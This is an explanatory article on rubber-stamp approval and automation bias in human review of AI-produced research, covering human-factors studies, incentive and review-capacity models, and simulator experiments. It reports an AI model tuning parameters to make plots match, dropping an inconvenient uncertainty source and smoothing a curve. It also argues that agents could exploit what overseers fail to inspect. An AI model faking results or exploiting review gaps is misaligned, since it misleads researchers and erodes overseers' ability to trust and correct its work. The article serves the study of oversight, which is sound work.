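# Rubber-stamp approval and automation bias in human review of AI-produced research

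## What it means to approve AI-produced research

AI-produced research consists of hypotheses, experiments, code, analyses, proofs or papers that an AI system has mostly made and that then go to a human reviewer for approval. The reviewer may be the scientist who set the task, a colleague who must accept a change to shared code, or a journal referee. Other people use, publish or build on the output because the reviewer approved it. Rubber-stamp approval is approval without the checking it is supposed to certify. The output may still be correct, but the approval adds no evidence that it is, and the people who rely on it usually cannot tell that the checking was skipped.

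Psychologists and engineers have studied people who supervise usually reliable machines since at least the 1980s, first in process plants and cockpits and later in hospitals. AI companies now describe human approval as a normal part of their own research. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this definition does not require the human to understand what they approve.

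### Where a person signs off

In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz gives a detailed public account of one AI-produced paper. In December 2025 he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation about the shape of the debris from electron–positron collisions at a point where the standard approximations break down. He allowed himself only text prompts, so he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations. The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts.

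He gave his first approval when he chose the question, before Claude did any work. He picked a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so that he could check every step. When an AI system proposes the question, a proper check means searching the literature for earlier versions of the idea and asking what finding would count against it. It is easier to read only the system's own paragraph on why the idea is new. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed AI systems that carry out research and examined 24 runnable ones in detail. Only nine reported any method of checking novelty. Twenty-one disclosed at least one point of human involvement, but that can mean anything from supplying a topic at the start to approving every step.

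The next thing to approve is the code. Claude compiled an old simulation program, wrote analysis scripts and, after some trouble with factors of two, produced a plot in which theory and simulation agreed. A reviewer can accept code because of such a plot or because the tests pass. Checking it properly means running it on cases with known answers, reading the parts the conclusions depend on, and comparing it with an independent program. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen describes a physicist who supervised Claude as it wrote about 2,100 lines of cosmology software. The physicist had an established program to compare it with, and the two agreed to within about 1%. Schwartz had no such reference for his new calculation. At one stage, it took hours of debugging to find that Claude had coded a simplified formula instead of the one in the paper.

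After three days, Schwartz had a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. When he read it properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. A later plot showed a convincing uncertainty band around the prediction, but Claude had left out one source of uncertainty because it came out too large, and had then smoothed the curve. Worse, the paper's central formula was wrong because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz did not spot this right away, and he needed hours to confirm where the fault lay. Re-deriving the formula revealed the error, which inspecting the figure could not have done because the correct final plot looks similar to the faked one.

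He also asked OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini to check Claude's calculations. They caught errors, but he found a few places where all three models had missed terms. Checking a result with other models takes less work than deriving it by hand, and is better than reading the summary.

An outside reviewer may be unable to check the work properly. A reviewer needs the seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) to repeat a run exactly, and the execution traces, or logs, to see what the system did. Ding and colleagues found released code for 83% of the systems they examined, but seeds or traces for only 38%.

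Authors give the final approval when they put their names on a paper. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but arXiv, the server where physicists and computer scientists post papers, does not allow it because an AI system cannot take responsibility. He wrote in the acknowledgments that he was fully responsible for the content. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, restated the principle in a post that FlowingData (2026) reprinted, saying that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, however it was produced. Authors now face a one-year ban if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check what the AI wrote. Dietterich's examples, which 404 Media quoted, include invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text. The Next Web rightly called the policy deliberately narrow, since it catches authors who did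 not read their paper. Someone could study the faked plot in Schwartz's case carefully and still sign the paper without risking a ban.

Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless", and they hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it. Schwartz observes that graduate students often sign papers they cannot fully understand, and that the senior scientist carries the blame. This is compatible with Bodkin and colleagues' position, which requires only that the responsible people understand the key aspects between them. Still, "meaningless" seems too strong. Suppose a proof assistant, a program that mechanically verifies formal proofs, accepts an AI-written proof, and the reviewer confirms that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. The reviewer's approval is then meaningful even if they haven't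 followed each line. Whether the reviewer has checked the work is a better test of an approval than whether they understand all of it, though most research can't be verified by such a program, so checking it will still take a good deal of comprehension.

### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a researcher who would normally spend an afternoon in the literature might instead accept an AI system's statement that nobody has tried an idea. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its error rate warrants, and so missing its failures. A scientist might read the logs of the first ten overnight runs, find no problems, and stop opening them even though one run in twenty still goes wrong.

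Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. At one point Schwartz asked Claude to look for further mistakes and it found none, although the doctored uncertainty band was still in the draft. If he had stopped checking then, he would have made an omission error. A commission error is following wrong machine advice despite available contrary evidence. Claude's drafts often contained formulas that disagreed with its own working notes in the same folder, and a reviewer who built on the drafts' formulas would have made a commission error. The opposite failure, automation neglect, is giving correct machine advice too little weight, as when a referee dismisses a sound analysis on learning that an AI system ran it.

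In *Ironies of Automation*, a study of process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer decides faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". She also doubted that making operators keep a written log, a classic remedy, would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her argument applies only in part to research, because a reviewer can take a week to re-derive a paper's formula, while a plant operator has to check the controller as it runs. Where approving research becomes impossible,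 the cause is more likely to be the volume or difficulty of the work than the speed of a single decision.

In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a decision-making shortcut, in which people rely on the machine's cue as they would on other rules of thumb. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* defines omission and commission errors in terms that later work has largely kept. Her commission errors include both failing to look at the other evidence and looking at it but trusting the machine anyway. The distinction matters for research because putting the raw data one click away helps only reviewers who weren't looking at it.

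Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often because of false alarms. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it, as when designers and managers leave people only the tasks that weren't automated. A laboratory that assigns one scientist to approve more AI-written analyses than anyone could read commits abuse in this sense, and blaming the scientist for complacency would overlook how the job was designed.

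Researchers still disagree about how separate bias and complacency are. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), argued that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena and that attention is central to both. Romeo and Conti, in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), describe the literature as divided and use the words interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping where the evidence allows, because looking too seldom and weighing information badly need different remedies. However, it is rarely clear from a record of a missed error which of the two happened.

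### Measuring deference

Deference here means accepting more of a machine's output than one's own checking supports. How often people approve is a poor measure of it. Suppose an AI system submits 400 results, of which 380 (95%) are correct and 20 are wrong. A right decision means approving a correct result or rejecting a wrong one. Four imaginary reviewers handle the results as follows.

| Reviewer | Correct results approved (of 380) | Wrong results approved (of 20) | Approval rate | Right decisions |
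|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything properly | 380 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Rejects one in twenty at random | 361 | 19 | 95% | 90.5% |
| Rejects 20 results, all of them correct | 360 | 20 | 95% | 90% |
| Signs everything unread | 380 | 20 | 100% | 95% |

Three of the four reviewers have the same 95% approval rate, including the best and the worst. The share of right decisions is not a much better guide, since the reviewer who reads nothing also scores 95%. Only the column for wrong results shows who is rubber-stamping. The same is true at other levels of AI accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

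*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) excluded studies that measured only agreement with the AI, accuracy, or changes of opinion. It reserves "appropriate reliance" for telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Because these terms describe outcomes, a reviewer who does every reasonable check and still passes a subtle error has over-relied, but has not rubber-stamped the work. A study of rubber-stamping therefore also needs some record of what the reviewer did, such as which files they opened or whether they reran anything.

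A study needs wrong outputs, but a good system rarely produces them, so experimenters usually plant them. But as Bainbridge foresaw, people stop trusting a machine that fails artificially often, and the experiment no longer resembles the job.

It also needs a comparison group without the AI. Suppose reviewers approve 12 of the 20 wrong results. If people doing the same analyses unaided make the same mistakes in 11 of the 20 cases, the AI accounts for very few of the errors, but if they make them in 2, it accounts for most. Skitka's report includes such a comparison. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events but stayed silent on six of them. The others faced the same six events with no aid, so any difference in misses came from the aid's presence. She also gave the aided group six wrong instructions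 that their gauges contradicted, after telling them that the gauges were always accurate. Commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, have no equivalent comparison, because a person without an aid has no instruction to follow.

An experiment on research review could also give both groups the same flawed analysis, telling one that it came from a colleague and the other that it came from an AI. This would test whether reviewers defer to machines more than to people. The question is reasonable because Schwartz said he would have had to check everything from a new graduate student too.

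Another approach uses each person as their own baseline. The participant answers, sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this kind of step-by-step protocol in 20 of the 22 studies they kept. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the outcomes that count. When the person starts right and the AI is wrong, they either keep their answer or over-rely on the AI. When the person starts wrong and the AI is right, they either switch or wrongly keep their answer. If the two agree from the start, researchers can't infer reliance. The method also makes people think before they see the AI's answer, whereas a scientist who opens a finished AI-written analysis has often formed no answer of their own.

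*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies skip these distinctions and measure only whether a person with AI does better than the person alone. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to adopt a tool, but it cannot detect rubber-stamping, because someone who is right 80% of the time alone would improve to 95% by accepting every output of the system in the table.

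*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself). It recommends human decisions at defined points, with looser approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. But a long record of approvals demonstrates reliability only if reviewers checked the work they approved.

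### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the only studies that can isolate a cause, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong and decides who sees them. But they are less realistic. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and a student with nothing at stake may defer either more or less than a professor whose name goes on the paper.

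Work records, such as logs of how quickly programmers approve code changes or how often doctors override alerts, show what professionals do on ordinary days. But the analyst seldom knows which approved items were wrong, and can't tell from the log whether a ten-second approval reflects negligence or a trivial change.

Case reports, such as accident investigations and the accounts by Schwartz and Nguyen, follow the sequence of events closely enough to show where a check failed or held, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Schwartz was an expert who chose a problem he could verify and expected mistakes, so his account is good evidence that a polished draft can hide a wrong central formula. A single case can't show how many researchers would have found the error.

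## Why reviewers stop checking

Psychologists have mostly explained skipped checks by what happens to a reviewer's attention, and economists by what the reviewer gains or loses from checking. A third explanation is that reviewers have less time than proper review requires, whatever their motives. All three can be true at once, but they predict different things about when reviewers will stop checking and what would get them to start again.

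### Attention, effort and responsibility

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey start from the fact that all of a person's tasks draw on the same limited attention. People tend to monitor a system less when it is reliable and consistent. Parasuraman and Manzey call this tendency complacency potential, and a person's attitude to technology can strengthen or weaken it. It leads to missed errors mainly when something else needs attention. The studies they reviewed found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one. A scientist with one AI-written analysis to approve and a free afternoon may read it carefully despite trusting the system. If a grant application is due the same day, the scientist will probably spend less time on the analysis because, unlike the application, it already looks finished.

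The model also has a feedback loop. When a system is usually right, failing to check it usually does no harm, so each uneventful approval makes the next check seem less necessary. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect. Checking should therefore decline gradually during a run of good output and recover after a visible failure. The recovery is likely to be weaker in research than in a cockpit. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot may discover a problem within minutes, but a wrong formula in a paper can go unnoticed for years, and by then the reviewer may have approved hundreds of other outputs.

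Reviewers can also look at the evidence without paying enough attention to take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey use this to explain why some people follow wrong advice even after opening the display that contradicts it. If this explanation is right, a log of which files a reviewer opened will overstate how much the reviewer checked.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that simple learning can produce much of this pattern. The model, a simulated network of simple units whose connections change with experience, reproduced the basic complacency effect and the effects of task complexity, varying machine reliability, and occasionally returning control to the operator. A simulated network has no attitude towards its work, so a decline in monitoring is not by itself evidence of a careless attitude. The effect of returning control suggests that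 a scientist who sometimes does an analysis without the AI would check the AI's next analysis better.

Parasuraman and Manzey review three reasons why people rely on a machine's advice. One is that people save mental effort where they can, and accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. If this is the main cause, reviewers will probably check more when checking is quicker, and they will probably also rely on easily judged signs of quality, such as good writing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a tired or disengaged overseer who accepts an AI agent's reasons as long as they are fluent. Fluency is a poor guide to a language model's understanding because the model writes equally well when it is wrong, as in the professional-looking first draft in Schwartz's physics project. It may be a fair guide to a student's understanding, because confused students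 tend to write confusingly.

People also believe the machine knows more or analyzes better than they do. A reviewer who defers for this reason may do so even when the check is easy and contrary evidence is on the screen. The effect should be strongest where reviewers doubt their own competence, as when a biologist approves a statistical model they couldn't have built. Seeing the system fail or bringing in a statistician should help this reviewer more than quicker checks, which would do little.

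The remaining reason is that people feel less responsible when they share a task. Psychologists have long known that people often work less hard in groups than alone, and a person may treat a machine as another member of the group. If so, each extra checker lowers the effort of the others. When a laboratory adds an AI reviewer to screen AI-written code, its human reviewers could check less, perhaps by enough that total checking falls. Making one named person answerable for the result should help, unless that person believes the AI knows better.

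These predictions are hard to separate in practice, because a reviewer who signs a 40-page analysis after two minutes could be saving effort, trusting the system and counting on a colleague all at once. The best way to find out which cause has the largest effect is to change one condition at a time, for instance by making the check quicker.

### When a check pays

Skipping a check can also be the right decision. A check is worth doing when it saves more than it costs:

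p × d × H > c

A check is worth doing when p × d × H > c, where p is the probability that the output is wrong, d is the probability that the check catches the error, H is the harm the error would do, and c is the time the check takes, with H and c both measured in hours. Suppose a wrong analysis, once approved, wastes 100 hours of other people's work, and a proper check takes two hours and catches 70% of errors. If 5% of analyses are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 hours, which is more than the two hours it takes. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 1.4 hours and isn't worth doing. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.9%.

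Now suppose that a new AI model lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%, and the reviewer sensibly stops checking. Before, 5 of every 100 analyses were wrong, and on average 1.5 of them got past the reviewer. Now 2 are wrong and both get through, so colleagues receive more wrong analyses than they did with the worse model. The laboratory is still better off, because the hours lost to checking and harm combined fall from 350 to 200 per 100 analyses. But anyone who still takes the reviewer's signature to mean that the work was checked is worse off, unless the reviewer tells them that the policy has changed.

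The result depends heavily on how much time an error would waste. If it would waste 1,000 hours, the same two-hour check is worth doing at any error rate above about 0.3%. A shorter check is also usually possible. If an error would waste 100 hours and the error rate is 2%, a 20-minute look at the riskiest step that catches 30% of errors saves 36 minutes on average, so it is worth doing even though the full check isn't. A low error rate can therefore justify a shorter check, but it doesn't justify approving work unread.

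The calculation so far counts everyone's hours equally, but the reviewer spends the two hours checking and may bear very little of the 100 hours of harm. A reviewer who expects to bear a tenth of the harm gains only 0.35 hours from a check at the 5% error rate, and won't find a two-hour check worthwhile until more than 28% of the analyses are wrong. For a check to be worthwhile at 5%, the reviewer would have to bear at least 57% of the harm. Between error rates of 2.9% and 28%, checking is worthwhile for the laboratory but not for this reviewer. A purely self-interested reviewer will rubber-stamp work throughout that range, even if they are attentive and don't trust the machine too much.

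An employer could try paying people to check carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have found that this gets harder as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) explains it with a simple model in which the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the person misses the error. If the employer pays only for accurate results, the cost of keeping the person working grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%.

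In the example above, with a 5% error rate, an unread approval is right 95% of the time and a checked one 98.5% of the time. If reviewers get a bonus for each correct output, checking therefore raises their chance of earning it by only 3.5 percentage points. To make up for two hours of work, the bonus has to be worth about 57 hours' pay. At a 2% error rate it has to be worth 143 hours' pay, and at 0.1% more than 2,800. A penalty of the same size for each wrong output would give the same incentive and cost the employer far less, but few people would take a job with such a penalty. Paying for the check itself avoids the problem if the employer can tell whether the reviewer did it.

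Reviewers also have to estimate the error rate, and their own experience is a weak guide. With an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 70%, a check finds something wrong only 3.5% of the time. A reviewer who does 20 full checks, or 40 hours of work, has a 49% chance of finding nothing. Every check was worth doing on these numbers, but a reviewer who found nothing could easily conclude that the system hardly ever fails and that checking is a waste of time. A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning about the error rate. If the developer changes the model, or the laboratory moves it to a harder kind of problem, the error rate can rise without the reviewer noticing. A few checks may be worth keeping for the information they give, even if the errors they catch wouldn't justify each one.

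The error rate may depend on how people review. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge them partly by whether users approve of the results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that this can create a loop in which careless approvals reward output for getting past careless reviewers. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also choose its explanations or timing to take advantage of that. This is an argument about what could happen, not a measurement, but it gives a reason to doubt that p stays fixed while checking declines. It also means that rubber-stamping an output can do harm even when the output is correct, because the approval doesn't teach the system which of its habits deserved approval.

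### Whether "complacency" explains anything

If skipping a check can be sensible, a missed error does not prove that the reviewer was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Someone who monitors several things has to look away from each of them some of the time, and will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule. Before calling a person complacent, an investigator has to work out how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less often. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki add that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

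The objection is sound. In the example, the reviewer who faces a 2% error rate follows the best policy available and misses every error. But this doesn't show that people usually check as often as they should. Judging that requires a standard for how much checking is best, and *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to provide one. It calculates the most efficient way for people to divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best division was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed less efficient monitoring among participants with constant, highly reliable automation. This is some evidence that steady reliability distorts people's monitoring and doesn't just lead them to save effort sensibly. The finding that reliability doesn't affect the best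 strategy can't carry over directly to research, where a check may take hours and the error rate largely determines whether it is worthwhile.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), they use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that researchers have adopted as if it were scientific. They argue that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable specifics, that such models cannot be falsified, and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

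If a reviewer approves a paper with a wrong formula, an investigator might conclude that the reviewer was complacent and cite the wrong formula as evidence. No fact about the case could contradict that diagnosis, and it doesn't identify anything to change. Dekker and Hollnagel would have researchers rely less on inferred states of mind and instead study performance, here by recording details such as how long the reviewer spent on the derivation and whether they compared it with the source.

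Accident investigators can apply the label "complacency" broadly. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many uneventful shifts would have fit the same description, since most people who do a job every day are familiar with it.

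Aerossurance prefers the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones's proposal to distinguish between failing to see a risk and seeing it but accepting it. In one near miss, a team had walked back along a line with trains running without incident, and assumed that doing it again after lunch would be fine. This looks like a failure to see the risk. In research, one reviewer might believe the error rate is 1% when it is 5%, while another knows it is 5% but won't bear the harm. Better information would help only the first reviewer.

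Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 by defending three related concepts: situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the system one is supervising), mental workload, and trust in automation. They argued, citing a large body of experiments, that each concept is distinct from performance, can be falsified, and can be measured through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. This is a good answer for those three concepts, but it leaves the criticism of complacency unanswered.

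A charge of complacency can also be made testable by following Moray and Inagaki and stating beforehand how much monitoring the error rate warrants. A record of what the reviewer did can then show that the charge is false. Such a standard also moves the discussion away from the reviewer's character, because a conscientious person with too little time can still fall short of it. The next question is then why they had so little time.

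Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extended their criticism to the whole field in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. In their view, the field treats people as unreliable machine parts that training, procedures and automation should correct. They argue that human variability keeps systems running, because real work never quite matches what managers imagine. They cite a study of anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitoring system before each heart operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. No procedure covered this, and the equipment was useful only because the staff adapted to it.

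Experienced reviewers adapt in the same way. They approve a routine plot with little checking and spend a day on a result that looks slightly too clean. Requiring the same 30-minute checklist for every output would make the record look better but could easily make the review worse. However, deciding what to check takes skill. Hollnagel and Dekker restate Bainbridge's point that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for, and researchers who only approve analyses may lose the ability to do them. Even a skilled reviewer, who can choose the ten outputs most worth examining out of 20, will leave most unexamined if there are 2,000.

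### When the work exceeds the hours

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this limit into a model. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a period and L the reviewer time that each needs for a proper check. Their product, V × L, is the review load. Let C be the review capacity, meaning the reviewer time available for proper checks in the same period. Proper review of everything is possible only if

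V × L ≤ C

The coverage ratio, C / (V × L), expresses the same condition as a single number. When it falls below one, reviewers must leave some outputs unchecked or check each less thoroughly. This holds however diligent they are, which is the main difference from the theories about attention and incentives. Better pay or a stronger sense of responsibility cannot help a reviewer who is already using every available hour.

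The model also gives a date. Suppose that capacity stays fixed and that the load grows by a fraction g each year, so that g = 1 means it doubles. Write s for the initial slack, which is capacity divided by load at the start. After t years the load has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t, and it reaches capacity when that factor equals s. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

A laboratory with 50% more reviewer time than it needs has s = 1.5. If its review load doubles every year, t = ln(1.5) / ln(2), or 0.58 years, so it can check everything properly for about seven months.

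Doubling the number of reviewers doubles s and adds exactly one year, since the load takes one year to double. Ten times as many reviewers would add less than three and a half years. Steady hiring also delays the limit only slightly. If the laboratory adds a fifth of its original capacity every year, the limit arrives after nine or ten months instead of seven. Naito calculates that at a slower growth rate of 30% a year, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4. Capacity keeps up for good only if it grows by at least the same percentage each year as the load.

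Naito concludes that slowing the growth of the load is the more lasting remedy, but doubling the reviewers can delay the limit longer when a laboratory has little spare capacity. At s = 1.5 and 100% annual growth, the laboratory reaches its limit in seven months. Cutting growth to 50% extends that to one year, and doubling the reviewers extends it to 19 months. If the laboratory starts with eight times the capacity it needs, it reaches the limit in three years. Doubling the reviewers extends that to four years, and halving the growth rate extends it to just over five.

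Once the load exceeds reviewers' capacity, missed errors rise faster than the load. If reviewers receive V outputs in a period, with an error rate p and a detection rate d, they miss V × p × (1 − d) errors. As V rises beyond capacity, d falls, and both changes increase the number missed. The table shows a laboratory that starts with 200 outputs a month and has time to check 300. As before, 5% of outputs are wrong and a proper check catches 70% of errors. Reviewers approve whatever they don't have time to check.

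| Year | Outputs a month | Properly checked | Coverage ratio | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 1.5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 800 | 300 | 0.38 | 40 | 10.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 300 | 0.19 | 80 | 10.5 | 69.5 |

Volume grows eightfold in three years, and missed errors grow about 23-fold. The laboratory sees only the number of errors caught, which levels off after the first year. A manager who tracks that number would find nothing alarming, because reviewers keep finding about ten problems a month and output has risen sharply. Naito makes the same point about institutions, which respond to the errors they observe and get no signal from the rest.

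Overloaded reviewers could also spend less time on each output. If the 20-minute look described earlier catches 30% of errors, looking briefly at all 800 outputs in the second year would catch 12 errors, more than the full checks do, in less than half the time. Review can therefore still be useful when the coverage ratio is below one, but a brief look is not the review that the approval is supposed to certify. Naito expects some overloaded reviewers to do worse than this and judge submissions by other signals, such as the author's affiliation or reputation. Research has found that patent examiners search less and grant more when they have less time for each application, which supports the general idea that time pressure makes reviewers more lenient.

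Naito argues that a lower error rate doesn't reduce the need for review if volume grows faster than errors become rarer. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Suppose the error rate in the laboratory above halves every year, exactly offsetting the growth in volume. The number of wrong outputs stays at 10 a month, but missed errors still climb from 3 to almost 9 in three years, because reviewers see a shrinking share of the work. Naito adds that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so the catch rate may fall as well.

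The time each check takes may not fall either. Naito divides it into working out what kind of claim a passage makes, judging the claim, and acting on the judgment, for instance by writing a reasoned rejection. He argues that only the judging takes less time as AI becomes more accurate, largely because people do less of it. He seems too pessimistic about the first step in research, since a laboratory can require its AI system to label which statements are measurements and which are guesses, then audit the labels. Naito also says that the evidence for growth in time per item is weaker than the evidence for growth in volume.

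Letting AI systems check each other's work would increase review capacity much faster than hiring. Naito responds that a person who is accountable for the result must then check the AI verifier. That is true, but the person doesn't have to repeat all of its work. They can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of its decisions by hand, and the sample doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of decisions. The estimate is only as good as those checks, though, and would miss errors that both the AI and the person tend to overlook.

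Naito calls the inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" because nobody has yet measured V, L and C for a real institution and shown that review fails where the model predicts. In his simulations, which used assumed values, institutions started with two to ten times the capacity they needed and then relied only on adding reviewers and tools. The load exceeded capacity in year five in the median run, and within two years when volume grew by 50% to 100% a year. These figures follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts for research or any other field.

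The model applies only where errors can do serious harm, a person or organisation is accountable for them, no mechanical check can establish correctness, and anyone may submit work. It therefore excludes results that a proof assistant can verify. The open-submission condition fits journals, where submissions are growing quickly, better than it fits a laboratory that supervises its own AI systems. The laboratory decides how many systems to run and can slow them down when reviewers fall behind, so letting the coverage ratio fall below one is its own choice.

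Naito suggests that an institution use its own records to plot each reviewer's daily workload against the errors that later come to light, then set the workload below the level at which errors start to rise. Because many errors never come to light by themselves, he also suggests planting known errors from time to time and counting how many the reviewers catch.

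## Laboratory and cockpit simulator experiments

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments, mostly in simulated cockpits, in which they plant errors and count how many of them participants catch. None of the participants reviewed research, but the experiments provide the best evidence on whether automation itself makes people miss errors, and some evidence on what people are doing when they miss them.

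### Monitoring with and without other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

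People caught 33% of the malfunctions the automated routine missed when its reliability was constant, and 82% when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had no manual tasks and only monitored the system, they caught nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

The single-task version shows that the failures were easy enough to see. It also counts against the idea that people simply trusted the routine too much, since they had the same reasons to trust it when they had nothing else to do. They missed failures when other work competed for their attention, and Parasuraman and Manzey later built their attention model around this result. The constant groups included people whose routine was consistently poor, so it seems that people stop watching even a poor machine if its performance is steady.

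These participants saw many failures, whereas someone who supervises a good system may see one in a month. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore gave people a single failure to catch in a 30-minute session. Only about half of those with several tasks caught it, and fewer did when it came late in the session than early, so monitoring got worse within half an hour. The "about half" isn't directly comparable with the earlier experiment's 33%, which is a share of failures rather than people.

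### An aid that helps and misleads

Neither experiment shows whether people would have missed the same problems without automation. Skitka's flight experiment made that comparison by giving an automated aid to half of its 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent when it should have alerted students to six and gave wrong instructions for another six, making it 94% reliable on each measure and 88% reliable overall.

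Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none, and nine followed all six.

The aided group nevertheless did better overall, as the average numbers of correct responses show.

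| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the events where it failed, a gain of 0.13 per good event and a loss of 0.52 per failure. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have increased total correct responses as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events.

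The loss may even be overstated. Unaided students got 99% of the 12 special events right but only 82% of the others, probably because Skitka scored the special events leniently, for example by counting any response to an unannounced event as noticing it. The comparison of 2.44 missed events with 0.18 is still fair, because the same scoring applied to both groups.

Judged only on total accuracy, the aid was worth adopting, since aided students made 11.3 errors on average and unaided students made 16.3. But the aid also changed which errors people made. More than half of the aided students' errors came on the 12 events where the aid failed, while nearly all of the unaided students' errors came on the other 88. This matters for research because scientists often find mistakes by comparing independent work. Ten analysts who make different mistakes will disagree in places, and someone will look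 into why. If all ten defer to the same AI system, they will tend to make the same mistake and agree with each other.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so exaggerated faith in it doesn't explain their errors. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. They thought nearly one in five instructions was wrong and knew that the gauges were always accurate, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

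Students who said that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, made more omission errors (correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (about 0.6). This fits the idea that people put in less effort when they share a task, but the students answered these questions after the flights and may partly have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

### Failing to look and failing to see

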